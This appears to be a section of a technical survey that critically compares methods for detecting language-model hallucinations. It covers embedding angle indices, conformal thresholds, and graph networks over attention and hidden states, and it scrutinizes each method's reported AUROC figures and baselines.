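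Training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a program that negates sentences by rule and trained an encoder on the results. The encoder then handled negated sentences far better and other edits about as well as before. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* proposes a similar method, with training examples from a language model. Both methods supply contrasts that ordinary training batches lack. Extending them to factual errors would be harder, because a program can negate any sentence by rule without the facts it would need to label "Sydney" as wrong.

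### Three types of hallucination

Marín derives a classification of hallucinations from the training argument. For each question, he imagines a "plausibility region" containing the embeddings of all answers that share vocabulary, names and sentence structure with correct ones.

- Type I, unfaithfulness: the system has a source document, but the answer stays closer to the question than to the source.
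- Type II, confabulation: the answer falls outside the plausibility region. An example is the claim that FDIC, the name of the US agency that insures bank deposits, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control".
- Type III, factual error: the answer is false but falls inside the region. An example is the claim that the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000, twice the real limit.

He predicts that embeddings can reveal the first two types but not the third. This is partly true by definition, because he defines the types by where the embeddings lie. If an answer lies outside the region containing all plausible answers, its embedding must differ from theirs. The classification is informative only if someone can identify an error's type from the text and then check whether detection succeeds or fails as predicted. The classification also gives no estimate of how many of a model's errors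 are of each type.

### The ratio of two angles

For Type I, Marín uses the Semantic Grounding Index (SGI). Let θ be the angle between two embeddings, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity. For an answer *r*, a question *q* and a source *c*,

SGI = θ(*r*, *q*) / θ(*r*, *c*)

An answer 50 degrees from the question and 40 degrees from the source has an SGI of 50/40 = 1.25, while one 35 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the source has an SGI of 0.70. The idea is that an answer moves towards the source's content when the model uses the source, and stays near the question when it doesn't. Marín calls staying near the question "semantic laziness" and treats SGI values below 1 as a sign of hallucination.

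*Semantic Grounding Index* (Marín, 2025) first tested the ratio on 5,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request. SGI averaged 1.19 for correct answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones, and AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 across five encoders.

The geometry also sets limits on the ratio. By the triangle inequality, θ(*r*, *q*) can't exceed the sum of the other two angles or fall below their difference, so

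|θ(*q*, *c*)/θ(*r*, *c*) − 1| ≤ SGI ≤ θ(*q*, *c*)/θ(*r*, *c*) + 1

If the source is 50 degrees from the answer and 20 degrees from the question, the SGI must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. If the source is instead 60 degrees from the question, the range widens to between 0.2 and 2.2. Marín inferred that the index should work better when question and source are far apart, and AUROC did rise from 0.72 in the third of items with the smallest angles between them to 0.83 in the third with the largest. This increase is an empirical finding, because the wider range allows the groups to separate but doesn't guarantee that they will.

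AUROC also rose with answer length, from 0.77 for the shortest third to 0.89 for the longest, and fell with question length. Even a high SGI did not reliably indicate a correct answer in this sample, since about 65% of the answers in the top tenth by SGI were hallucinated.

The 2026 paper reports an average AUROC of 0.805 on 10,000 HaluEval answers, but this probably does not independently confirm the 2025 results. In an earlier version of the 2026 paper, the results for three of the five encoders match the 2025 results to every printed digit, although the sample had doubled. That version also lists the 2025 figures for the encoder MiniLM under sentence-t5-large, and the 2025 average over all encoders as MiniLM's result.

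A more serious problem for the index is that a simpler score, the cosine similarity between question and answer, did better. This score ignores the source, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval. The paper's averages also place correct answers closer to the question than hallucinated ones, the opposite of what semantic laziness predicts. The two groups in HaluEval therefore don't seem to differ mainly in whether the answer uses the source.

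### The direction from question to answer

Type II errors can occur without a source, so Marín proposes a second measure, the Directional Grounding Index. It starts from the direction in which an answer lies from its question:

**δ** = (**r** − **q**) / ‖**r** − **q**‖

Here **q** and **r** are the embeddings scaled to length 1. The typical direction **μ** is the average of **δ** over a reference set of correct answers, scaled to length 1. The index for a new answer is **δ** · **μ**, which ranges from −1 to 1.

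In two dimensions, a question at (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to both an answer at (0.6, 0.8) and an answer at (0.6, −0.8). If the typical direction from question to correct answer is (−0.6, 0.8), the first answer has an index of 0.98 and the second has an index of −0.45. The index can therefore distinguish answers that are equally far from the question, if correct answers to different questions tend to lie in a common direction from their questions.

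In the earlier version of the paper, embeddings separated true answers from false ones only within a single benchmark. With a direction taken from HaluEval's own correct answers, the AUROC on its question-answering part was 0.99. Directions taken from other benchmarks averaged 0.50, and the directions for different benchmarks were almost at right angles. Marín concluded that the index detected how a model writes when asked for a false answer.

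### False answers from one person

To avoid that artefact, Marín collected false answers from a non-expert, who answered 212 questions from memory in nine subjects, including programming, finance and medicine. He adapted the procedure from neuropsychology, where researchers ask people questions they can't answer and record what they say anyway. He paired each false answer with a correct one based on authoritative sources and kept their lengths within 20% of each other. The false answers averaged 57 words and the correct ones 56.

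He describes three patterns in the false answers:

- The answer keeps the vocabulary of the field but gets the facts wrong. One answer about Roth IRAs, a type of US retirement account, invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals.
- The answer keeps the form of a correct explanation but fills it with the wrong content. Asked about the GROUP BY command in the database language SQL, the writer describes dividing a query among several computers instead of combining rows.
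- The answer invents a mechanism from a neighbouring topic. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer describes the repair of misfolded proteins.

Marín expects the last pattern to be the easiest to detect because it adds words, such as "chaperones", that a correct answer would not contain.

On these pairs, cosine similarity to the question identified the correct answer in 69% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that embeddings can detect errors other than those a model was instructed to write. But one person wrote all the false answers, while the correct ones came from authoritative sources, so a difference in authorship could explain part of the result, as in the 2025 experiment by Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro. False answers written by a person may also differ from a language model's errors.

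The 2026 paper does not report the Directional Grounding Index for the 212 pairs, although it says the index beats an entailment model on expert-annotated errors. The earlier version reported that the index reached an AUROC of 0.96 on human-written errors, using 142 samples from finance, medicine and law. The writer of those errors followed rules that called for redefined terms, invented institutions and made-up mechanisms, which are the kind of error the index should detect most easily. With MiniLM as the encoder, the AUROC was only 0.80.

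### Common misconceptions

Marín tested whether embeddings miss Type III errors, using 800 true and false answers from TruthfulQA. The benchmark has no source documents, so he used only the angle between the question and answer embeddings. The angle averaged 44.8 degrees for true answers and 43.7 for false ones, and the AUROC was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. He explains that "the Sun's distance causes seasons" and "axial tilt causes seasons" are about the same topic, so their embeddings lie close together.

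The result fits the hypothesis, but it covers only one benchmark and one measure. In the earlier version, the directional index reached 0.76 on TruthfulQA when the reference direction also came from TruthfulQA. Marín now attributes the detectable signal in such datasets to the style of the people who wrote the answers. This may be right, but TruthfulQA can't refute the hypothesis if chance-level results count as support and better results are attributed to style. A clearer test would use pairs of answers that differ in a single name or number, so that both have the same style.

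Marín's earlier version suggests that SGI could detect a wrong deposit limit if given a source document, because the answer would then be unfaithful to the document. His own argument makes this doubtful. If changing one figure hardly moves the embedding, the wrong answer is about as close to the document as the right one.

### A threshold with guaranteed coverage

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well similarity to a source reveals hallucinations. He combined three scores with equal weights:

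- one minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest source document
- one minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's content words with no similar word in the source

He then chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which ranks the scores of answers known to be hallucinated. With 99 such answers and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new hallucinated answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold and being missed. This guarantees about 95% coverage for any distribution of scores, as long as new hallucinations resemble those in the calibration set. It does not limit how many correct answers are flagged, so even a detector with a useless score can reach 95% coverage by flagging nearly everything.

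| Dataset | Coverage | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% | 97.9% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% | 47.5% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% | 50.0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50.0% | 91.6% |

For the first dataset, Sinha paired each document with the answer to a different question on a similar topic. The detector separated these mismatched answers from the correct ones perfectly, so it can recognise an answer that doesn't belong with its document. This is only weak evidence that it can detect ordinary hallucinations, because a model rarely answers a different question from the one it was asked.

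On HaluEval, the detector flagged every correct answer. Relaxing the coverage target didn't help much. At 80.6% coverage, it still flagged 90.2% of correct answers, while random flagging at the same coverage would have flagged 80.6%. The false positive rate was higher than the coverage at all four settings, so the score was worse than random near these thresholds. Some hallucinated answers must lie closer to the source than almost any correct answer.

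The average HaluEval score was 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for correct ones, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC is

Φ((0.332 − 0.302) / √(0.14² + 0.12²)) = Φ(0.163) ≈ 0.56

The worse-than-random results show that the distributions are only approximately bell-shaped, so the true value could be lower. Sinha also reports that the two distributions overlap by 28%, but bell curves with these averages and spreads overlap by about 89%. His overlap figures also don't match the false positive rates. WikiBio has the largest overlap, 68%, but a much lower false positive rate than HaluEval.

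### Conflicting results on HaluEval

Marín's index had an AUROC of about 0.80 on HaluEval, while Sinha's detector appeared useless on the same benchmark. The results disagree partly because the two papers report performance differently. If scores for correct and hallucinated answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the false positive rate at 95% coverage of hallucinations is Φ(1.645 − *d*), where *d* is the difference between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.805 corresponds to *d* = 1.22, so Marín's index would flag about 67% of correct answers at that coverage.

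The rest of the disagreement comes from what the scores compare. The figures marked "est." rely on the bell-curve approximation.

| Score | Texts it compares with the answer | AUROC | False positive rate at about 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha's combined score | source | 0.56 (est.) | 100% |
| Semantic Grounding Index | question and source | 0.805 | 67% (est.) |
| Cosine similarity | question | 0.941 | 29% (est.) |

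In HaluEval, an answer's similarity to the source barely helps separate true answers from false ones, its similarity to the question helps a lot, and the ratio of the two angles falls in between. The comparison is rough because the encoders and samples differ, but it suggests that the useful signal is in how the answer relates to the question, perhaps because ChatGPT worded its false answers differently from the correct ones. If so, the two studies agree that similarity to a source does not reveal HaluEval's false answers.

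### A language model as judge

To show that the HaluEval errors can be detected at all, Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini the source and the answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. It flagged 7% of correct answers (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%) and caught 67% of hallucinated ones. The embeddings flagged 100% of correct answers, but at a threshold set to catch 95% of hallucinations. For a fairer comparison, Sinha estimated the false positive rate of his own score when it catches 67% of hallucinations, and got about 78%, still far above GPT-4o-mini's 7%.

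His results are less clear-cut than his conclusion that reasoning succeeds where every method based on "semantic similarity" fails, a category in which he includes entailment models. A calibrated combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of correct answers at 93% coverage. Under the bell-curve approximation, it would flag only about 19% at the judge's coverage of 67%, which is worse than the judge but far better than the embeddings. An OpenAI encoder with 3,072 numbers per text still flagged all the correct answers, so a larger embedding didn't solve the problem.

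### Do better models make detection harder?

Sinha argues that embeddings become less useful for detection as language models improve. In the WikiBio biographies, GPT-3 often invented facts that had little to do with the source. ChatGPT was trained with human feedback, which he believes makes errors more plausible and keeps them closer to the source. He examined 30 examples each from WikiBio and HaluEval, and classed 73% of the WikiBio errors as fabricated facts and 87% of the HaluEval errors as subtle rewordings or inferences.

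The datasets differ in text length and subject as well as in the model that wrote them. GPT-3 made its errors without being asked to, while ChatGPT was instructed to write convincing false answers. Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as "real" hallucinations, but their plausibility may come from those instructions.

The WikiBio result is also uncertain. About 92% of its 238 texts count as hallucinated, so the 50% false positive rate is based on only about 19 correct texts. Flagging every text as hallucinated would be about as accurate as the detector, which scored 91.6%. Hallucinated texts have the higher average score in both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 in WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 in HaluEval, which contradicts Sinha's claim that WikiBio reverses the direction of the scores.

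RAGTruth allows a better comparison because it contains answers from several models to the same kinds of task. The false positive rate was 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral, with no clear trend. However, the test included only 65 correct answers in total, too few to detect a moderate difference between models. All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Testing the claim properly would require weaker and stronger models to answer the same questions from the same sources, with the same annotators judging every answer.

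## Do graphs of a model's internal computation separate them better?

An encoder receives only the finished text, but the attention weights and hidden states of the model that wrote it also carry information about how the text was produced. Several groups have built graphs from them. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, is the natural baseline because it uses the same model without a graph. In the most thorough comparison, a graph network's AUROC was 1 to 4 points higher than the best probe's, but only when the network had the right inputs for each dataset.

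### From attention weights to a graph

Suppose a source places an institute in Trondheim and the model writes "in Oslo". Take one attention head and three tokens: "Trondheim" from the prompt, and "in" and "Oslo" from the response. Each row of this invented table shows how the head divides one token's attention:

| | Trondheim | in | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trondheim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
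| Oslo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each row sums to 1, and the entries above the diagonal are zero because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The graph has three nodes and three edges: "in" to "Trondheim" with weight 0.7, "Oslo" to "in" with 0.6, and "Oslo" to "Trondheim" with 0.1. If the model had correctly written "in Trondheim", the last row might have been 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Some detectors use these weights without analysing the graph's shape. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Lookback Lens, which compares a token's average attention to the prompt with its average attention to the response so far. It divides the prompt average by the sum of the two, which gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14 for "Oslo" and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 for the correct answer's last token. The detector calculates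 this ratio for every attention head and trains a logistic regression on the results.

### The length of the connections to the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* introduces a detector called TOHA for answers that should rely on a supplied source. It scores an attention graph as follows:

1. Turn each weight *w* into a distance, 1 − *w*.
2. Set the distances between prompt tokens to zero.
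3. Find the shortest set of edges that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. This is a minimum spanning forest.
4. Divide its length by the number of response tokens.

In the example, the distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The shortest connection uses the first two, so the score is 0.7/2 = 0.35. The correct answer would score (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. A higher score is meant to indicate that the response adds something new to the prompt.

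However, a response token can connect to the prompt by attending strongly to another response token, even if it draws almost nothing from the source, so the score doesn't measure only use of the source. For example, if "Oslo" gave 0.9 of its attention to "in" and 0.05 to "Trondheim", the wrong answer would score (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.20, lower than the correct answer.

TOHA therefore needs labelled hallucinated and grounded answers to choose suitable heads, and it uses at most ten. The same four heads in Mistral 7B, and the same three in Llama 2 7B, separated hallucinated from grounded answers well on all three datasets compared. Some of these heads are associated with copying text, which suggests that the scores may reflect whether the model copied from its source.

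The table gives AUROC on three kinds of question answering and two summarization datasets. It compares the results with those of the best of eight other detectors on each dataset.

| Dataset | TOHA, Mistral 7B | Best other detector | TOHA, Llama 2 7B | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation) | 0.89 | 0.86, SelfCheckGPT | 0.90 | 0.76, semantic entropy |
| SQuAD (short passages) | 0.96 | 0.92, HaloScope | 0.87 | 0.75, EigenScore |
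| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.68, max entropy | 0.65 | 0.65, max entropy |
| CNN/DM and recent news | 0.60 | 0.60, max entropy | 0.56 | 0.60, SelfCheckGPT |
| XSum (very short summaries) | 0.66 | 0.71, max entropy | 0.68 | 0.64, SelfCheckGPT |

TOHA did well on short answers but was only slightly better than guessing on news summaries. Max entropy, which measures uncertainty in the model's output probabilities and uses no labelled examples, matched or beat TOHA in four of the ten tests.

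The comparison also favours TOHA in two ways. To keep the amount of computation similar, the developers gave SelfCheckGPT only one extra sample per question, and semantic entropy and EigenScore only five, though they ran the usual 20 samples separately. The eight detectors don't include an ordinary linear probe trained on the labelled answers that TOHA uses to select its heads. The results therefore show that a few attention heads are informative, but not that the shape of their graph is more informative than the hidden states.

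### Eigenvalues of attention graphs

Alansari and Luqman list two other detectors that describe an attention graph's shape. HalluZig treats the attention weights in successive layers as a changing graph and records how its connected structures appear and disappear. LapEigvals trains a logistic regression on the eigenvalues of a Laplacian, the same kind of matrix that Lin and colleagues built from sampled answers.

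The Laplacian of an attention graph is **D** − **W**, where **W** is the table of attention weights and **D** is diagonal. **W** has only zeros above the diagonal, so **D** − **W** does too, and its eigenvalues are therefore its diagonal entries. If each diagonal entry of **D** is the total attention a token receives, each eigenvalue is the attention that token receives from later tokens, because its attention to itself is subtracted.

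In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.8 for "Trondheim", 0.6 for "in" and 0 for "Oslo". The correct answer would give 1.5, 0.1 and 0. These numbers distinguish the two answers, but adding up the columns of the table would give the same information without any graph theory.

Frasca and colleagues tested LapEigvals on three sets of answers from Mistral 7B. A linear probe on the hidden states had a higher AUROC than LapEigvals on all three. The probe scored 0.770 against 0.729 on questions about films, 0.781 against 0.736 on mathematics, and 0.766 against 0.741 on WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

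### A graph network over attention and hidden states

Frasca and colleagues built a detector, CHARM, that learns which patterns matter instead of calculating a fixed score. In its graph, each token is a node, and an edge joins two tokens if the attention between them exceeds 0.05 in any head of any layer. Each edge carries the attention weights from all the heads. Each node carries the token's attention to itself and, in one version, its hidden state at layer 24.

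A graph network then updates each token's vector **h**ᵢ using the tokens to which it attends:

**h**ᵢ′ = up(**h**ᵢ, Σⱼ msg(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ, **w**ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ))

Here "msg" and "up" are small neural networks, **w**ᵢⱼ contains the attention weights, and *p*ᵢⱼ indicates whether token *j* belongs to the prompt or the response. For "Oslo", the network can add up the attention to the prompt (0.1) and to the response (0.6) separately, then calculate the Lookback ratio from the two sums. Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate both Lookback Lens and LLM-Check, another attention-based detector, to any desired accuracy.

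They tested CHARM in two settings. With Llama 2 7B, it scored individual tokens in answers to Natural Questions (NQ) and in summaries of CNN articles, both written from supplied documents. With Mistral 7B, it scored whole answers on the films, WinoBias and mathematics sets. The values are AUROC:

| Detector | NQ | CNN | Films | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best of three layers | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
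| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.719 | 0.744 | – | – | – |
| LapEigvals | – | – | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM, attention and hidden states | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

On each of the five datasets, the better of CHARM's two versions beats the best probe by 1.2 to 4.1 points, but neither version beats it on all five. The version that uses only attention falls behind the probe on WinoBias and mathematics, and the version that adds hidden states falls behind on NQ and CNN. Someone applying CHARM to a new task would need labelled examples to choose between them.

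The pattern makes sense when a document contains the answer, because attention can show whether the model used the document. It's more surprising that attention alone did best on questions about films, which come with no such document. Frasca and colleagues suggest that on NQ and CNN the hidden states gave the network irrelevant patterns to fit.

### What the edges add

Frasca and colleagues measured the graph's contribution by replacing message passing with ordinary network layers that process each token separately. AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN and from 0.817 to 0.806 on mathematics, where both values come from the best version they tried.

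On mathematics, the linear probe scored 0.781, CHARM without graph edges 0.806 and the full CHARM network 0.817. About two-thirds of CHARM's gain over the probe therefore comes from a more flexible classifier that averages over all tokens, rather than from the graph.

The CNN result shows a larger effect, but removing the edges removes both the pattern of connections and all the attention weights between tokens, which are stored on the edges. Lookback Lens summarizes those weights without a graph network, and its 0.744 is only one point below CHARM's score. The attention weights appear to matter more than how CHARM combines them.

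The exact set of connections matters little, at least on NQ. Raising the threshold for an edge from 0.001 to 0.5 reduced the average number of edges from about 198,000 to 1,100, but AUC-PR fell only from 0.401 to 0.384. The best threshold tested, 0.1, gave 0.410.

Frasca and colleagues also trained each detector on one of the two document-based datasets and tested it on the other without further training. The same model wrote the text in both cases.

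| Test | Lookback Lens | Linear probe | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, trained on CNN | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
| CNN, trained on NQ | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.641 |
| NQ, trained on NQ | 0.719 | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| NQ, trained on CNN | 0.620 | 0.638 | 0.655 |

When transferred between CNN and NQ, CHARM lost 11 points on CNN and 9 on NQ. It still beat the linear probe by one or two points on each, but the simpler Lookback Lens did best on CNN and had a slightly higher average over the two transfers (0.653, against 0.648 for CHARM).

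### Changing the weights of the edges

Attention graphs contain many edges with no obvious relevance to the answer, such as links to formatting symbols. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, try to suppress them. Their graph has the hidden states of one layer as nodes and attention weights as edges. For each edge with weight *w*, they calculate a sensitivity:

*s* = |*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|

*L* is the detector's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. The derivative measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. A small network uses *w* and *s* to strengthen or weaken the edge, and a graph attention network then classifies the answer. Calculating the loss requires the correct label, which isn't available for a new answer, so the detector needs a substitute, such as its own provisional prediction.

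Kong and colleagues describe this as a causal intervention, but it changes the graph given to the detector, not the language model's computation. A high sensitivity therefore means that an edge affects the detector's output, not that it caused the language model to hallucinate.

They compared the method with HaluGNN, their earlier graph network that leaves the attention weights unchanged, and SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states. The table averages AUROC over Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B:

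| Dataset | SAPLMA | HaluGNN | CausalGaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.803 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.877 | 0.887 |
| SciQ | 0.792 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| HaluEval | 0.781 | 0.895 | 0.921 |

Adjusting the edges adds 1.6 points on average. The paper emphasizes an improvement of more than 3.3% on TruthfulQA, but only the Qwen result matches that figure, and only when the gain is calculated in relative terms. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.8803 to 0.8805.

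The two graph networks beat the probe by 7 and 9 points on average, a wider margin than in the CHARM study, but the graph may not account for all of it because the classifiers also differ in other ways. CausalGaze first compresses each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128. When Kong and colleagues removed this step for Llama, AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.61, far below SAPLMA's, even though the network kept its edges. To isolate the graph's contribution, they would need to train the same network on the same compressed hidden states without edges.

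The size of the compressed vectors also affected the results. On HaluEval, AUROC for Llama ranged from 0.817 with vectors of 512 numbers to 0.928 with vectors of 128, a larger difference than between CausalGaze and HaluGNN. A high score on HaluEval may not require internal states, since Marín obtained 0.941 on the benchmark's supplied answers from the cosine similarity between question and answer.

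The evidence that the sensitivities themselves help comes from F1 scores. Replacing them with a constant lowered F1 by an average of 3.5 points across 12 model-dataset combinations, but raised it for Qwen on SciQ. Llama on HaluEval accounts for about 40% of the total drop, with F1 falling from 0.800 to 0.632. HaluGNN also had an F1 of 0.632 there despite an AUROC of 0.914, so a low F1 in this test may be due to a badly placed threshold rather than poor separation.

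### Links between sentences

Attention graphs have many thousands of edges, most of them between words with little meaning of their own. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, link whole fragments of text instead, such as sentences. Their method, SIRG, has four steps:

1. For each token in the answer, work backwards through the model and divide the token's score among the inputs to each layer, keeping the total constant. This is layer-wise relevance propagation, and it estimates how much each earlier token contributed.
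2. Keep only meaningful words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations, and combine their contributions into one weight for each pair of fragments.
3. Link each fragment of the answer to the earlier fragments that contributed most.
4. Give the text of these linked fragments to a classifier, which decides whether the answer fragment is hallucinated. The whole answer counts as hallucinated if the share of such fragments exceeds a threshold.

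The idea is that a hallucinated fragment depends more on what the model has already written and less on the source, as in the Oslo example. To check the links, Hu and colleagues removed fragments from 100 inputs. Removing the fragments with the largest estimated contributions changed the model's output much more than removing those with the smallest, so the graph reflects the model's computation to some extent.

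They tested SIRG on annotated answers by Llama models from RAGTruth, and on answers by Qwen 2.5 models to Dolly-15k questions, which GPT-4 labelled. LRP4RAG uses the same kind of contribution scores without building a graph, and the probe is linear. The paper reports F1 instead of AUROC:

| Dataset and model | Linear probe | LRP4RAG | SIRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 7B | 66.3% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
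| RAGTruth, Llama 13B | 71.6% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen 2.5 3B | 78.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 80.8% | 89.7% |

These scores are hard to interpret because the paper appears to mix two definitions of F1. For the Llama 13B answers, SelfCheckGPT's recall of 89.47% is 357 of the 399 hallucinated answers, so it is the share of hallucinations the method caught. For SIRG, the paper discusses the recall of correct answers, which are the majority in that set. At one lenient threshold, SIRG accepted every correct answer with a precision of 72.9%. That gives an F1 of 84.3%, higher than in the main comparison, although SIRG misses more hallucinations.

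The graph's contribution is also unclear. SIRG's classifier is AlignScore, a language model already trained to judge whether two texts agree, and the graph mainly selects which passages AlignScore reads. A useful control would select the same number of passages by text similarity, without the model's internals. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that passing the graph to the classifier as text ignores connections that run through several fragments.

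### Graphs of a reasoning step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trace a model's computation in more detail in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They graph the computation behind each step of the model's written reasoning, such as "15 + 7 = 22", and try to identify incorrect steps from these graphs.

A language model's attention layers alternate with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform each token's vector. The researchers replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP with only a few features active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the original vector's entries. The method then works backwards from the output and records which input tokens and features influenced it. In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and the edge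 weights are the strengths of the influences between them.

In a method called circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), the researchers kept the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They summarized each graph in a fixed list of measurements, including the number of active features, the density of connections and how central certain nodes are. They then trained a standard gradient boosting classifier on these measurements to distinguish correct from incorrect steps.

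| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K (word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Best baseline, AUROC | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| CRV, AUROC | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| CRV, false positive rate at 95% coverage | 79% | 37% | 80% |

The best baselines use only the model's output probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them. CRV beats these baselines by 8 to 17 points, the largest margin for any internal graph here, and it beats the linear probe by even more.

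However, the probe is an unusually weak baseline. It did little better than guessing here, whereas linear probes reached 0.71 to 0.78 in Frasca and colleagues' tests. It also used the average hidden state of a step, which may hide an error in a single digit, though a probe on the last token did slightly worse. CRV's measurements include the output's probability and uncertainty and the strength of the active features, none of which requires edges. A classifier using only these measurements would be a stronger baseline for judging what the edges add.

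The false positive rates are important because few steps contain errors. In the Boolean set, only 0.2% do. Among 100,000 such steps, a threshold that catches 190 of the 200 errors would also flag about 79,000 correct steps.

Zhao and colleagues also used their analysis to change individual transcoder features and reported that this corrected some faulty reasoning. Unlike CausalGaze's adjustments, these changes affect the language model's own computation, so the corrections are evidence that the features influence its answers, though not that the overall shape of the graph does. The researchers found that error patterns differ considerably between types of reasoning.

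### Access, labels and computing time

All these methods need access to the internals of the writer model, or of an open reader model that stands in for it.

Most of these methods also need labelled answers from the model under study. TOHA needs the fewest, and its developers used 100 in their main tests. CHARM, LapEigvals, CausalGaze, SIRG and CRV all train classifiers. CHARM's token-level tests need labels that mark the hallucinated part of each answer, and CRV needs a label for each reasoning step. For CRV's GSM8K data, a larger Llama model judged the steps and the researchers reviewed a substantial share by hand.

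The methods vary widely in how much computation they need. TOHA avoids repeated sampling and ran about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT using a single extra sample. CHARM's network takes about a thousandth of a second per answer once the graph is built. SIRG traces contributions for every generated token, and Kong and colleagues consider it impractical for long texts. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a research tool that needs too much computation for routine checking.

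### Tokens from the same prompt

The number of tokens in these datasets can make evidence look stronger than it is. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, demonstrated the problem while testing whether three proposed types of hallucination occupy different positions among clusters of token vectors. The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and a set of 15 prompts for each type:

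- Center-drift: prompts with almost no content, such as "It is", which should lead to generic text.
- Wrong-well: ambiguous prompts, such as "She picked up the bat and", which should lead the model to commit to one meaning.
- Coverage gap: unfamiliar technical combinations, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene", which should match no cluster well.

GPT-2 continued each prompt with 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. Korun did not include correct texts for comparison or check whether the continuations were hallucinated. The experiment therefore tests whether the types differ from one another, not whether hallucinations differ from correct text.

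No measure showed a significant difference between the center-drift and wrong-well groups in more than 3 of the 20 runs. The coverage-gap group's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that GPT-2 assigns to vocabulary items, were significantly longer than the wrong-well group's in 18 runs, and the typical effect corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81 between prompts. Korun attributes this to rarer vocabulary. In the hidden states, the coverage-gap group had the shortest vectors in 19 runs, but the difference from either other group was significant in only three or four. The group's prompts contain rare and invented words, which could explain both results.

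Some measures of direction, such as similarity to the nearest cluster, seemed to separate the groups much better when Korun counted every token as an independent observation. Counted that way, the difference in this similarity between the wrong-well and coverage-gap groups was significant in 80% of runs, compared with 5% when each prompt contributed one average. Across the comparisons, counting tokens separately made significant results 4 to 16 times as frequent.

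Tokens from one continuation share a topic, a style and much of their context, so they resemble one another whatever type of hallucination the prompt was meant to produce. If *m* tokens from the same prompt have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent tokens. With 60 tokens and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the factor is 6.9, so 900 tokens provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. With ρ = 1 they provide only as much as the 15 prompts. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro made the same mistake with their distances between answers.

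Repeating an experiment with new random seeds doesn't test whether the result depends on the particular prompts. A follow-up paper, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026), rescaled the hidden states so that small variations counted as much as large ones. With the original 15 prompts per type, center-drift and coverage-gap prompts differed significantly in how evenly their tokens matched the clusters in 13 of 20 runs, after correction for multiple comparisons. With 30 prompts per type, they did so in only one run. The original result came from the particular prompts, which were the same in all 20 runs.

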